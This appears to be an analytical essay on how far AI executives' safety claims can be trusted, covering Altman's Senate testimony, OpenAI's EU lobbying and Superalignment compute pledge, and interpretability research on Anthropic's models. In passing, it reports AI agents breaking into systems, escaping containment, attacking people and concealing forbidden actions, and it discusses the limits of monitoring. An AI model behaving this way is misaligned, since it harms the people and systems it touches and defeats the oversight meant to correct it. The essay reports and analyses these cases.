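Calo knows many of the people who signed the 2023 statement and thinks most of them are genuinely afraid, but he still expects the industry to gain from their fear. Dealing with bias or lost jobs costs companies money now, while they can respond to a distant threat with white papers and workshops. Saying that a product could end humanity also advertises how powerful it is. "Doomsaying is great marketing", he wrote in Undark, and that can be true whether or not the warning is sincere.

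Someone who expects AI to outdo people at nearly everything has reason both to fear it and to invest in it. An executive can also choose which of his honest opinions to repeat on television. If he repeats the ones that help his company, the overall impression is skewed even though each statement is sincere.

He may not notice that he is doing it. Cain cites research in which conflicts of interest distorted advice mostly unconsciously, and less often through outright lying. In the coin-jar experiment, advisors who profited from high guesses also made slightly higher private estimates, even though they were paid to get those right. This is only weak evidence of unconscious bias, because the difference was small enough that it could have been chance.

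If a leaked memo proved that one of the chief executives signed the statement purely to impress investors, a listener should disregard that signature and return to his earlier view of the danger, but he should not lower it further. Hinton would still have signed. The tobacco comparison supports this, because the cigarette makers' motives were a good reason to ignore their reassurances, but only medical research showed that smoking kills.

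Calo thought the danger was small because of a separate claim about the technology. In 2023 he saw no obvious path from models that predict the next word to an AI that could form a hostile intent or get around every effort to contain it. Evidence can bear on that claim, and the break-ins of 2026 count somewhat against it, although Claude got out through a connection that people had left open and Anthropic did not report any hostile intent.

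## Sam Altman before the Senate in 2023 and 2025

An executive's requests to lawmakers are more informative than his signature on a one-sentence statement, because anyone can later check whether he still asks for the same thing. When Altman testified before the US Senate on 16 May 2023, he asked for a government agency that would license the most powerful AI models. Testifying again on 8 May 2025, he agreed with a senator that requiring companies to get government approval in advance would badly hurt the country.

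### How he answered when pressed

The first hearing took place two weeks before Altman signed the extinction statement. He appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI. All three took an oath, according to the committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

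Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, read out Altman's 2015 warning that superhuman machine intelligence threatened human extinction. He suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman did not correct him and talked about employment, describing OpenAI's GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature" and predicting that future jobs would be better. Marcus then told the senators that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had yet to say what was.

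When Blumenthal let him respond, Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world, and that this could happen in many ways. "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he added. This guarded answer is about as imprecise as his 2026 remark that no one fully understands AI's consequences, because he did not say how likely the harm was, what form it would take or how many people it would affect.

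Altman was more specific later, when Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, and to name two or three reforms. He suggested, among other things, testing whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that he never stated the threat to humanity's existence in his own words, but he did propose a safeguard against one version of it.

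### The licence he asked for

Altman gave Kennedy three proposals. A new agency would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass specific tests for dangerous capabilities, such as self-copying, before release. Independent experts would audit whether each model met the standards, so the judgment wouldn't be left to the company or the agency alone.

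Senator Lindsey Graham had raised the agency and the licence earlier in the hearing, comparing them to how the government regulates nuclear power plants. Altman agreed with him, even when Graham pointed out that losing a licence could put a company out of business. A witness has obvious reasons to agree with a friendly senator, so that exchange alone is weak evidence of his own view. But Montgomery told Graham she did not think a new agency was needed, so a witness could disagree with him. Kennedy's question was also open, so Altman could have left the agency out of his answer.

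Altman's written statement was more cautious. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he wrote that the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a capability threshold. Licensing would let the government block a model, while registration would only require the company to tell the government about it. He also called for testing before release and publication of the results, but he did not propose a new agency.

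The proposal would have applied mainly to the largest developers. GeekWire reported Altman as saying that oversight should focus on the few companies able to train such models, including OpenAI. This somewhat weakens the charge of regulatory capture, because small rivals would not have needed a licence. The charge could still hold, though, because a costly licence would also protect OpenAI from any rival that grew large enough to need one.

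When Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that anyone could design such a scheme, Altman told her that he wanted the licence for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he said might take a long time, and not for what models could already do. On that account, the licence would not have restricted anything OpenAI was selling at the time, which makes his request look like less of a sacrifice.

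### What OpenAI asked for in Europe

By then, OpenAI had been lobbying on the European Union's AI Act for almost a year. Perrigo (2023) described this lobbying in the Time article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, using documents he obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests.

The Act puts strict duties, such as human oversight and traceability, on AI systems it classes as high-risk. In June 2022 three OpenAI employees told Commission officials they were worried that the law would put general-purpose systems, which can do many tasks, in that class by default. In September the company argued in a seven-page paper that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was not high-risk by itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses.

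In the paper, OpenAI asked officials to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work, and said the Act's rules on labelling AI content were enough. It also asked to be able to update a model for safety reasons without first waiting for a long official assessment, and for exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a person to check.

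The company got much of what it wanted. The version that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 left out the amendment and earlier wording that suggested general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk. It gave the makers of "foundation models" (powerful models trained on large amounts of data) a shorter list of duties. They had to assess risks, prevent illegal output and disclose whether they had trained on copyrighted material. Parliament also exempted systems that merely help people make decisions.

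Time called this the final text, but negotiations with the member states were still to come. The Act the EU adopted in 2024 kept separate rules for general-purpose models. Companies must test the most powerful ones for serious risks and report serious incidents, but they do not need a licence to release them. So for these models, the law that OpenAI had worked to soften was less strict than what Altman had proposed to the Senate.

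It is unclear how much of this was OpenAI's doing, because Microsoft and Google had also lobbied against the burden on companies that build general-purpose systems. OpenAI told Time that it had commented on the draft at policymakers' request, that the Act had changed substantially since then, and that it had supported the separate category for foundation models. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that OpenAI boasted to politicians about its safety measures but objected when anyone suggested making those measures a legal minimum.

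The lobbying does not flatly contradict the testimony. OpenAI opposed strict rules in Brussels for models it already had, while Altman asked in Washington for strict rules on models that nobody had built. Someone who thought GPT-3 fairly harmless and its distant successors dangerous could sincerely hold both positions. So could someone who wanted to look responsible without being restricted. Altman's position once the more powerful models were close would be better evidence of his motives.

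### The second hearing

In his written statement to the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), Altman said OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's time in office. By his own reasoning of 2023, this made licensing more urgent, but he did not mention licences, a new agency or compulsory audits. He wrote briefly that AGI would create new risks and had to be safe, and predicted that the good would outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude". Most of the statement was about the benefits of AI and what it would take to build more of it, including Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American AI infrastructure.

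The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, was hostile to regulation and compared a failed California safety bill to a motor-vehicle office for registering AI models. He then asked Altman how much it would harm the race for AI if America followed the EU and created a "heavy-handed prior approval" process. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." The exchange appears in *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025), published by the news site Tech Policy Press.

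Altman was answering a question from Cruz about government approval, which Cruz had made sound as unattractive as he could. The introduction to the transcript overstates Altman's answer by describing it as a rejection of proposals that developers vet their systems before release. Later in the hearing, Altman called outside testers a critical part of OpenAI's own process.

A licence that a company needs before releasing a model is a form of prior approval, and Altman did not explain how his earlier proposal differed from the one he was condemning. He said America would fall behind if it restricted training data too tightly, could not build enough infrastructure and chips, or kept companies from making products people wanted. None of these is an argument about whether a government should test models for dangerous capabilities.

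His example of harm from European regulation was also weak. He said OpenAI had an in-joke about announcing new features as "not available in the EU" because of the long process there. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, three months after the hearing, so the delays must have come mostly from other rules, such as privacy law, or from OpenAI's caution about them.

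Senator Brian Schatz asked Altman whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no. He said some policy was good but that it could easily go too far, and that he had become more afraid of this "as I've learned more about how the world works". He compared AI to air travel, where passengers trust that the plane is safe without testing it themselves. The comparison is an odd one for a warning about too much regulation, since passengers can trust the plane partly because regulators have to certify an airliner before it carries them.

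| Subject | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval | An agency should license the most powerful models | A heavy-handed version would be disastrous |
| Safety standards | Models must pass set tests before release | Industry should work out standards first, and government can then adopt them |
| Outside checks | Independent audits should be compulsory | Outside testers are critical to OpenAI's own process |
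| Arrival of AGI | May take a long time | Expected during Trump's term |
| The danger | Could "go quite wrong" | Calls for "humility and some caution" |

### Why his advice changed

Altman may never have wanted the licensing he asked for. OpenAI's lobbying in Europe supports this, as does his remark to Hirono that the scheme was for future models. Asking also carried little risk. Senator Richard Durbin said at the 2023 hearing that Congress was not designed to deal with rapid change, and it had not created the agency by the time Altman returned in 2025. Altman had also earned goodwill. Durbin called the 2023 hearing historic because he could not recall large companies pleading with senators to regulate them.

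But Altman was already planning a letter on regulation in 2015, before he had a product to protect. If he had only wanted praise, he could also have asked for something vaguer than an agency with the power to shut his company down.

He may instead have become less worried about AI, though there is little sign that he ever stopped worrying. By 2025, hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT each week without a catastrophe, and his written statement that year was far more cheerful, although he had also written in 2023 that the benefits of OpenAI's existing tools vastly outweighed the risks. But when Senator John Fetterman asked at the 2025 hearing about the "singularity", the idea that AI will start to improve itself and transform the world, Altman said that people could not quite wrap their heads around what these tools would be able to do. He voiced similar unease two months later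 and again in September 2026.

Altman's own explanation was that he had come to distrust the remedy. A person can fear AI as much as ever and still conclude that a licensing agency would be slow or incompetent, or would hold back American companies while Chinese ones caught up. He told Cruz that America's lead was not long. This explanation is coherent, but he never said what he had learned about how the world works, or that it had changed his mind about licensing in particular, and no senator asked. His AGI forecast makes the explanation harder to accept, because he gave up the remedy just as he was predicting that AGI, which it was meant for, would soon arrive.

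The political climate had changed as well. Durbin, Graham and at least two other senators supported the idea of a federal AI agency at the 2023 hearing, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In 2025 the chairman praised Trump for reversing President Biden's approach to AI. By then Altman had joined Trump to announce Stargate, and OpenAI needed the government's help to get enough electricity, building permits and chips. In both years Altman told the chairman or a senior senator roughly what that person wanted to hear.

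In 2025, Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's leading Democrat, asked the four witnesses whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, should set standards for AI. The witnesses from AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft said yes. Altman disagreed, saying that he didn't think it was necessary but that it could be helpful.

Politics is probably the main reason for the change of tone, but it can't be the only one. OpenAI was resisting particular rules in Europe in 2022, and it opposed California's main AI safety bill in August 2024, months before Trump won the election. The record best fits a pattern in which Altman supported strict rules while they were distant and general, and he or his company objected when they became concrete. The motive could be self-interest or an honest belief that most actual regulation is bad. Records of what OpenAI's lobbyists told American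 officials in private between the two hearings would help show which it was.

Neither appearance should count for much in judging the danger itself. Altman's 2023 request is weak evidence that he thought a catastrophe likely, because he gave up so little by making it. His 2025 answer to Cruz is no evidence that the danger had shrunk.

### What testimony adds to an interview

Under American law, a witness under oath who says something important that he does not believe commits a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, whereas lying on a podcast is usually not a crime. A separate law against false statements can apply to witnesses in congressional investigations even if they have not taken an oath. This may matter for the 2025 hearing, since Lima-Strong's lightly edited transcript does not include an oath.

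These laws work best for facts about the past or present. In 2018 Michael Cohen, Trump's former lawyer, pleaded guilty to lying to Congress about when negotiations over a building in Moscow had ended. Prosecutors could compare his account with emails and other records. In 2023 Altman told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI. He also said that the company had spent over six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. Documents could prove either claim false, so a listener has some reason to trust them more than if he had made them on a podcast.

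Perjury is harder to prove for Altman's opinions about the future. If AGI doesn't arrive by the end of Trump's term, his prediction will have been wrong, but that won't make it a lie. A witness can in principle commit perjury by stating an opinion he doesn't hold, but prosecutors would have to prove what he thought when he testified. A private message saying the opposite would help them, though he could still reply that he had been unsure. A case based on "it can go quite wrong" would be even harder to build, since almost nobody would deny that a powerful technology can. Testifying under oath therefore adds little to the credibility of statements about the size of the danger.

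Perjury law does not punish evasive answers that are literally true either. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a film producer, who was under oath, whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The producer answered that his company had once had one, which was true, but did not mention that he had had one himself. The Supreme Court threw out his perjury conviction because the answer was literally true, and said it was the questioner's job to notice the evasion and press him. Marcus did something similar when he pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman had talked about jobs, and without Marcus he might not have mentioned harm to the world.

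An interviewer can also press a guest, but may need the guest's goodwill to get another interview. Senators do not have that worry, and several of them with different politics question the same witness. But they have little time. In 2023 each senator had seven minutes, and in 2025 they spent much of the hearing on electricity, permits and competition with China. This may partly explain why nobody asked Altman about the licence.

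The lasting benefit of a hearing is the record. The Judiciary Committee printed Altman's spoken answers, his prepared statement and his written replies to four senators' further questions, so anyone can check the context of a quotation and a later committee can question him about his old answers. Senators will get only an opinion if they ask whether AI is dangerous. The record is more useful when they ask about past events, such as whether OpenAI's safety staff objected to its latest release, because the company's own emails could later contradict the answer.

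## OpenAI's 2023 pledge to solve the control of superintelligence

On 5 July 2023, seven weeks after Altman first testified to the Senate, OpenAI published *Introducing Superalignment*, in which chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike wrote that "we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI". They announced a team, Superalignment, that they would lead together and that aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date". This promise was harder to check than it looked, although a spending promise should be easier to check than a signature or a request to Congress.

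### The admission and the plan behind it

Developers usually align a chatbot by having people rate its answers and training it to give the kind they prefer. This works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Sutskever and Leike expected the method to fail for a system much smarter than people, because people would be unable to judge its work. They thought such a system might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction.

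OpenAI planned to build an AI about as capable as a human alignment researcher and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. To train it, OpenAI would use AI systems to help people judge answers that were too hard to judge alone, and study how models behave on tasks that nobody can supervise. It would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside a model, and deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods could detect them.

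This admission was precise for an executive's warning, because Sutskever and Leike named the method that would fail and explained why. It also required little sacrifice from OpenAI, since the post was partly a job advertisement and an important unsolved problem helps attract ambitious researchers. The pledged computing power made the admission more credible, because OpenAI could not use the same chips for its products.

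### What the 20% covered

OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Read literally, this means a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which it could use at any time until July 2027, rather than a fifth of all the compute it would use in those years.

Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, enough to use 25 a year for four years. Its pledge would then have committed 20 units to the project, or 5 a year if spread evenly. Suppose also that it kept buying more and its total use tripled every year.

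| Year of the pledge | Total used | Owed to alignment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| Second | 75 | 5 | 6.7% |
| Third | 225 | 5 | 2.2% |
| Fourth | 675 | 5 | 0.7% |
| All four | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

The company could also keep its pledge by giving the project no computing power for three years and all 20 units in the fourth, when they would make up 3% of its total.

Many people thought the promise was bigger. The South China Morning Post ran a headline about a mission that would use a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. Leike himself left out the baseline when he tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount" (quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI*, 2023). Even on the narrow reading, the pledge was probably a lot of compute for one research team.

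It was also unclear which teams would get the compute. Sutskever and Leike first mentioned the 20% right after announcing the new team, as a contribution to "this effort". Further down, they wrote that it was for the problem of superintelligence alignment and that they expected many teams to contribute. But they described OpenAI's work on making current models such as ChatGPT safer as separate, so a reader could reasonably assume that it would not count toward the 20%.

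### What the team received

In December 2023 the team published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Researchers can't yet study how people supervise a superintelligence, so the team had a weak AI model supervise a stronger one. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model roughly as capable as GPT-2, which was released in 2019. GPT-4 outperformed the weaker model, and with an adjusted training method it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This was a promising start on one part of the plan, though GPT-4 still performed worse than it could when trained on correct answers.

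In mid-May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI within days of each other. The company disbanded the team, which had about 25 remaining members. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that their work would become part of OpenAI's broader research. Leike gave his reasons on X on 17 May, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

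Four days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to 20%, according to six people familiar with it. OpenAI divided up its computing power every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between quarterly allocations, but managers routinely turned the team down. One source said nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of it at the end.

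Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to fire Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost its only member with enough influence to win it a larger share. But one source said the shortage had existed from the start. If that is right, the boardroom fight cannot fully explain the shortage, and the people who controlled the budget may never have accepted the team's understanding of the pledge.

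Kahn's sources were anonymous, and most research teams want more computing power than they get. But former insiders have made similar claims under their own names. William Saunders (2024), a former team member, told the Senate that both leaders and many of the most important researchers had quit after a struggle for resources. Leike also took a risk by speaking, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed the company to take back former employees' vested shares if they criticised it. Altman said that he had not known about this clause and that OpenAI had never used it, but a departing employee could not have counted on that. However, Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month, and both he and Saunders saw the dispute from the team's side.

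### How OpenAI replied

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Altman and Brockman had already replied to Leike on X, thanking him and writing that safety work had to "match the stakes of each new model". They emphasized testing models under development more than working out in theory how to control future ones. That may be a good way to make products safer, but the pledge concerned systems that did not exist yet.

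That summer Senator Brian Schatz and four other senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research, and requested the actual percentage only if it would not. They left out the words "secured to date". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that the company was upholding the commitment. He wrote that it covered computing resources OpenAI had already secured, and that the company had always meant it for safety work across all its teams. NDTV then repeated the larger version, reporting a promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing resources.

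Sutskever and Leike had expected many teams to contribute, which gives Kwon some support. But he replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety in general, which could include stopping ChatGPT from giving harmful answers. OpenAI may well be keeping the pledge by his definition, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is keeping the original one, because he did not say how much computing power the company had used and it had until 2027 to use the rest. The evidence supports the charge that OpenAI denied the team computing power that the announcement had led people to expect it would get, but does not prove that OpenAI broke its word.

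### People and computing power since then

More safety staff left in the following months, and by August nearly half of those working on AGI safety had gone, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). John Schulman, the co-founder who took over alignment research from Leike, moved to Anthropic that month, though he said publicly that OpenAI's leaders had supported the work. At the end of the year OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which studied how prepared it and the world were for AGI. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified in the Musk trial that OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without such work (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She also placed the end of Superalignment in late 2024, but reports from the time put it in May.

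These departures are only a rough guide to how many people at OpenAI work on alignment, because the company reassigned some researchers and could hire others.

In August 2026, OpenAI published a different 20% figure. The month before, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that a new system for monitoring the riskiest work added about 20% to the computing used by whatever it covered. If it covered a tenth of OpenAI's computing, for example, it would add 2% to the total. This extra computing is also used to monitor models, which is different from research into how to align them.

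OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Those delays probably cost it more than any computing power it is known to have given Superalignment. But OpenAI would have found it hard to carry on as before, because it had just suffered a very public failure and could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in its own safety rules.

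OpenAI's admission has barely changed since 2023. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer", as quoted in The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026). He also conceded that OpenAI was becoming less able to monitor its models by reading their written reasoning.

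In the same essay, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), he recalled a night in mid-2023 when new results convinced him and a colleague that they would live to see machines smarter than people. They stayed at the office wondering how to alert others. OpenAI made its pledge around the same time, so if he remembers correctly, some of its senior researchers were sincerely worried. Sutskever and Leike wrote the announcement, but they did not have final authority over the budget. A company can therefore fail to act on an admission even when the people who wrote it were sincere.

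Pachocki still prioritizes building an automated alignment researcher, as Sutskever and Leike did. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also called *An Alien Mind*, objects that this looks very similar to building an AI that improves itself. If he is right, a company could describe the same project as safety research or as an attempt to win the race, and a pledge to spend more on alignment would do little to restrain the company.

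### What makes a pledge checkable

To compare an admission with later conduct, an outsider needs a quantity, a date, a baseline and someone who can verify the result. OpenAI's newer promises are weaker on these points than its 2023 pledge. Pachocki wrote that the company would withhold further scaling "as needed". Nine days later, in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman said the company should not train or deploy models without a credible case that they were aligned and that it could control and monitor them.

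| Commitment | Quantity | Date | Baseline | Who can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for alignment (2023) | 20% | July 2027, with nothing due earlier | Power secured by July 2023, an amount OpenAI did not publish | OpenAI |
| Solving superintelligence alignment (2023) | The "core technical challenges" | July 2027 | None needed | AI and safety researchers |
| Withholding further scaling (2026) | "As needed" | None | None | OpenAI |
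| A credible safety case (2026) | Depends on what counts as credible | Before training or release | None | Whoever judges the case |

A better pledge might have committed the team to using a set amount of chip time by July 2024, for example at least 5 million hours out of 100 million that OpenAI held under contract when it made the promise. These figures are invented, but real ones would have shown within a year whether the company was on schedule. The pledge would also have needed a definition of alignment research and an auditor with access to the usage records. In November 2026 OpenAI let four outside organisations begin assessing its models and safeguards from inside the company (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Assessors like these could check such records if their agreements covered them.

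A company could use all the computing power it pledged, however, and still not learn how to control superintelligence. The four-year goal was to solve the problem. Sutskever and Leike wrote in a footnote that this would include convincing the machine learning and safety community that they had solved it, so OpenAI could not simply declare success. With seven months left, Pachocki's essay suggests that the company will miss the goal. That would not be a sign of bad faith, because the goal was ambitious and Sutskever and Leike had warned that they might fail. The computing pledge is a fairer test of follow-through because OpenAI could decide for itself whether to keep it.

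Kahn could investigate the pledge only because OpenAI had given a number. Other companies may conclude it is safer not to give one. Anthropic, for instance, aims to use interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, but there is no agreed way to count the problems. Listeners should also give less credit to promises that nobody can check, because criticising only broken promises will encourage executives to make vaguer ones.

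## Dario Amodei on not understanding how AI models work

Probably the most quoted admission about AI is that developers do not know why their models do what they do. Amodei gave the best-known version in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that an ordinary program does something because a person wrote an instruction for it. But he conceded that when a generative AI system summarises a company's accounts, "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level", why it picks one word over another or sometimes makes a mistake. He called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

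Altman had conceded much the same thing eleven months earlier. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in May 2024, he told an interviewer, "We certainly have not solved interpretability."

### The missing qualifications

People often shorten Amodei's sentence to a claim that nobody has any idea how AI works, dropping the important qualifier "at a specific or precise level". In a footnote he compared AI models to economies, snowflakes and the development of the human brain, all of which people understand in principle but not in detail.

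Amodei was also hopeful in the essay, and felt that researchers were "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". He wrote that models behaved in unexpected ways but that none of this had yet become a major concern, and that nobody had solid evidence of AI deceiving people or seeking power in real use. That is less reassuring now. By December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was listing things Claude and other models had done, which included attacking real people and systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions (Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*).

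Altman qualified his remark by saying that we do not understand one another's brains neuron by neuron either, yet we know that people can follow rules and we can ask them to explain themselves. That is a fair point about people, but it relies on the explanations being roughly accurate. Anthropic had to withdraw its first account of the 2026 break-ins because it had trusted Claude's statements about its own beliefs. Amodei compared questioning a model about deception to asking someone whether he is a terrorist, which may teach you something but is obviously unreliable.

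Amodei's admission also served his company's interests. In the essay, he advertised jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team, argued for restricting chip exports to China, and said that Anthropic hoped for a commercial advantage in industries that need explanations for decisions. He thought it was too early for governments to require companies to inspect their models' internals, so he was not inviting a costly rule either.

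But outsiders can check his claim. Several companies publish the parameters of large models, and anyone with enough computing power can download one and try to explain its answers. University researchers who do this run into the same difficulties as Anthropic. If the companies were only pretending not to understand their models, somebody else should have explained them by now. This makes the admission much easier to believe than a forecast about superintelligence.

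### What developers know

Developers choose a model's architecture, its training data, and the procedure that adjusts its parameters. The architecture is usually a version of the transformer, a network that processes text in a stack of layers. Developers have a record of every parameter and can record every intermediate number while the model produces an answer, so in principle they could redo the calculation by hand.

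Developers usually cannot say what the numbers inside a model represent or which of them determined a particular output. If a bank's model turns down a mortgage application, its developers can list billions of multiplications that led to the refusal and still not know whether the applicant's income or postcode was decisive. They can change the postcode and see whether the answer changes, but they learn only about the changes they think of trying. For the same reason, they cannot reliably predict what the model will do in conditions unlike any they have tested.

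Researchers found artificial neurons in early image models that responded to wheels or to cars, but most of the neurons they examined in language models responded to a jumble of unrelated things. This makes it hard to understand a language model by working out what each neuron does. Amodei attributes the jumble to "superposition", meaning that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Anthropic used a mathematical technique called a sparse autoencoder to separate these concepts, and found more than 30 million "features", or recognisable concepts, in a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. If so, the company had found at most about 3% of them.

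Researchers can also find a feature without knowing what it does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both responded to the word "green" and looked nearly identical. When researchers suppressed one, the model said that grass was red. Suppressing the other made no difference, because it dealt with the numerical codes web designers use for colours. The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten such groups of similar features and asked it to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to affect the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5, it scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions. Adding information about what each feature connects to improved this to 0.355, which the researchers called "far from solved".

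### One result step by step

One of the more impressive results so far is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a technical paper that Anthropic's researchers published in July 2026. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarizes it for general readers. After each layer, a model's state at each word is a long list of numbers, and the model works out the next word from the final layer's list. The researchers built a tool, the Jacobian lens, that translates the lists in the middle layers into words.

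1. They run a thousand ordinary texts through the model. For each layer, they calculate how a tiny change in the state there would change the final state, both at that word and at later ones. They then average the results into a table, J. In symbols, J = average of (∂ final state ÷ ∂ state at this layer).
2. To read a new state, h, they multiply it by J and then by W, the table that the model itself uses to turn a final state into words. Leaving out some rescaling, word scores = W × J × h. The words with the highest scores are those that the state makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later on.
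3. They give the model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" shows up in the middle layers, although it appears neither in the prompt nor in the answer, "8".
4. They measure how strongly the state points towards "spider" and towards "ant", and exchange the two. If the strengths were 5 and 1 (invented figures), they would become 1 and 5, and everything else would stay the same. The model now answers "6".

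The fourth step matters most, because "spider" might have played no part in the calculation. The researchers also checked whether they had accidentally swapped in the answer along with the animal. Swapping the animal took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the number of legs, so the model seems to identify the animal before it works out the answer.

The researchers call the patterns that the lens picks out the J-space. At any moment it holds no more than a few dozen concepts.

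| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of the variation in internal activity that lies in the J-space | Never more than 10% in any layer |
| Swapping the hidden step in 50 two-step questions | Produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and on Opus 4.5 |
| Swapping countries, months, animals or number words across 16 kinds of question | Worked in 76 of 192 trials (40%), or 101 (53%) at double strength |
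| Removing the most active J-space patterns | Fluent writing survived, but multi-step reasoning fell to near zero |

The 10% measures how large the activity is, not how much of the model researchers understand, and small patterns can matter a great deal. In a further test on 90 questions, the researchers split the model's pattern for the hidden step into the part inside the J-space and the much larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the outside part.

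Swaps tended to fail when the lens had barely detected the original concept, and they worked badly for number words. The lens can identify only concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and elsewhere they are sometimes words the researchers cannot interpret.

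A more worrying failure came up when the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Asked to name the language, the model said French, and asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it continued in fluent Spanish. The model was evidently using information about the language that did not pass through the J-space. A harmful habit that training had reinforced strongly enough might bypass it too, and the researchers declined to claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to catch a misaligned model.

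Anthropic was studying its own models, so outside checks are valuable. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model with public parameters.

The result refutes the shortened version of Amodei's admission, because researchers can name a step in the model's reasoning on the spider question and change the answer by changing that step. The full version mostly still holds. Researchers cannot predict which other tasks will use the J-space, and in a large share of the trials the tool missed the relevant step or failed to control it.

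### "A tiny fraction"

Amodei repeated the admission in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his essay calling for slower AI development. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, quotes him as conceding that researchers still understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. The phrase is hard to test because there is no unit for measuring understanding, but it is consistent with the 3% estimate for features and with the trouble researchers have telling similar features apart. The field's most ambitious hope is to read a network from start to finish like a computer program. In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, were still studying the obstacles to this in a one-layer model.

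Some researchers think the field is too pessimistic. Cammarata, in *Neurons Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was largely a misreading of early evidence. In an old image model that helped establish the idea, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. He finds that 99–100% of them do after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in the model's size or training data. He says people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. A companion paper on language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as units whose functions researchers can state briefly and whose activity they can predict.

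Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis. He and Tigges's team work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. Amodei has an opposing interest, since his case for slowing down is stronger the less anyone understands the models. The two sides also disagree less than it seems, because someone could know what nearly every neuron responds to and still be unable to say how neurons combine to produce a decision. If Goodfire is right about neurons, though, Amodei's "tiny fraction" may soon be out of date.

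### The 2027 goal

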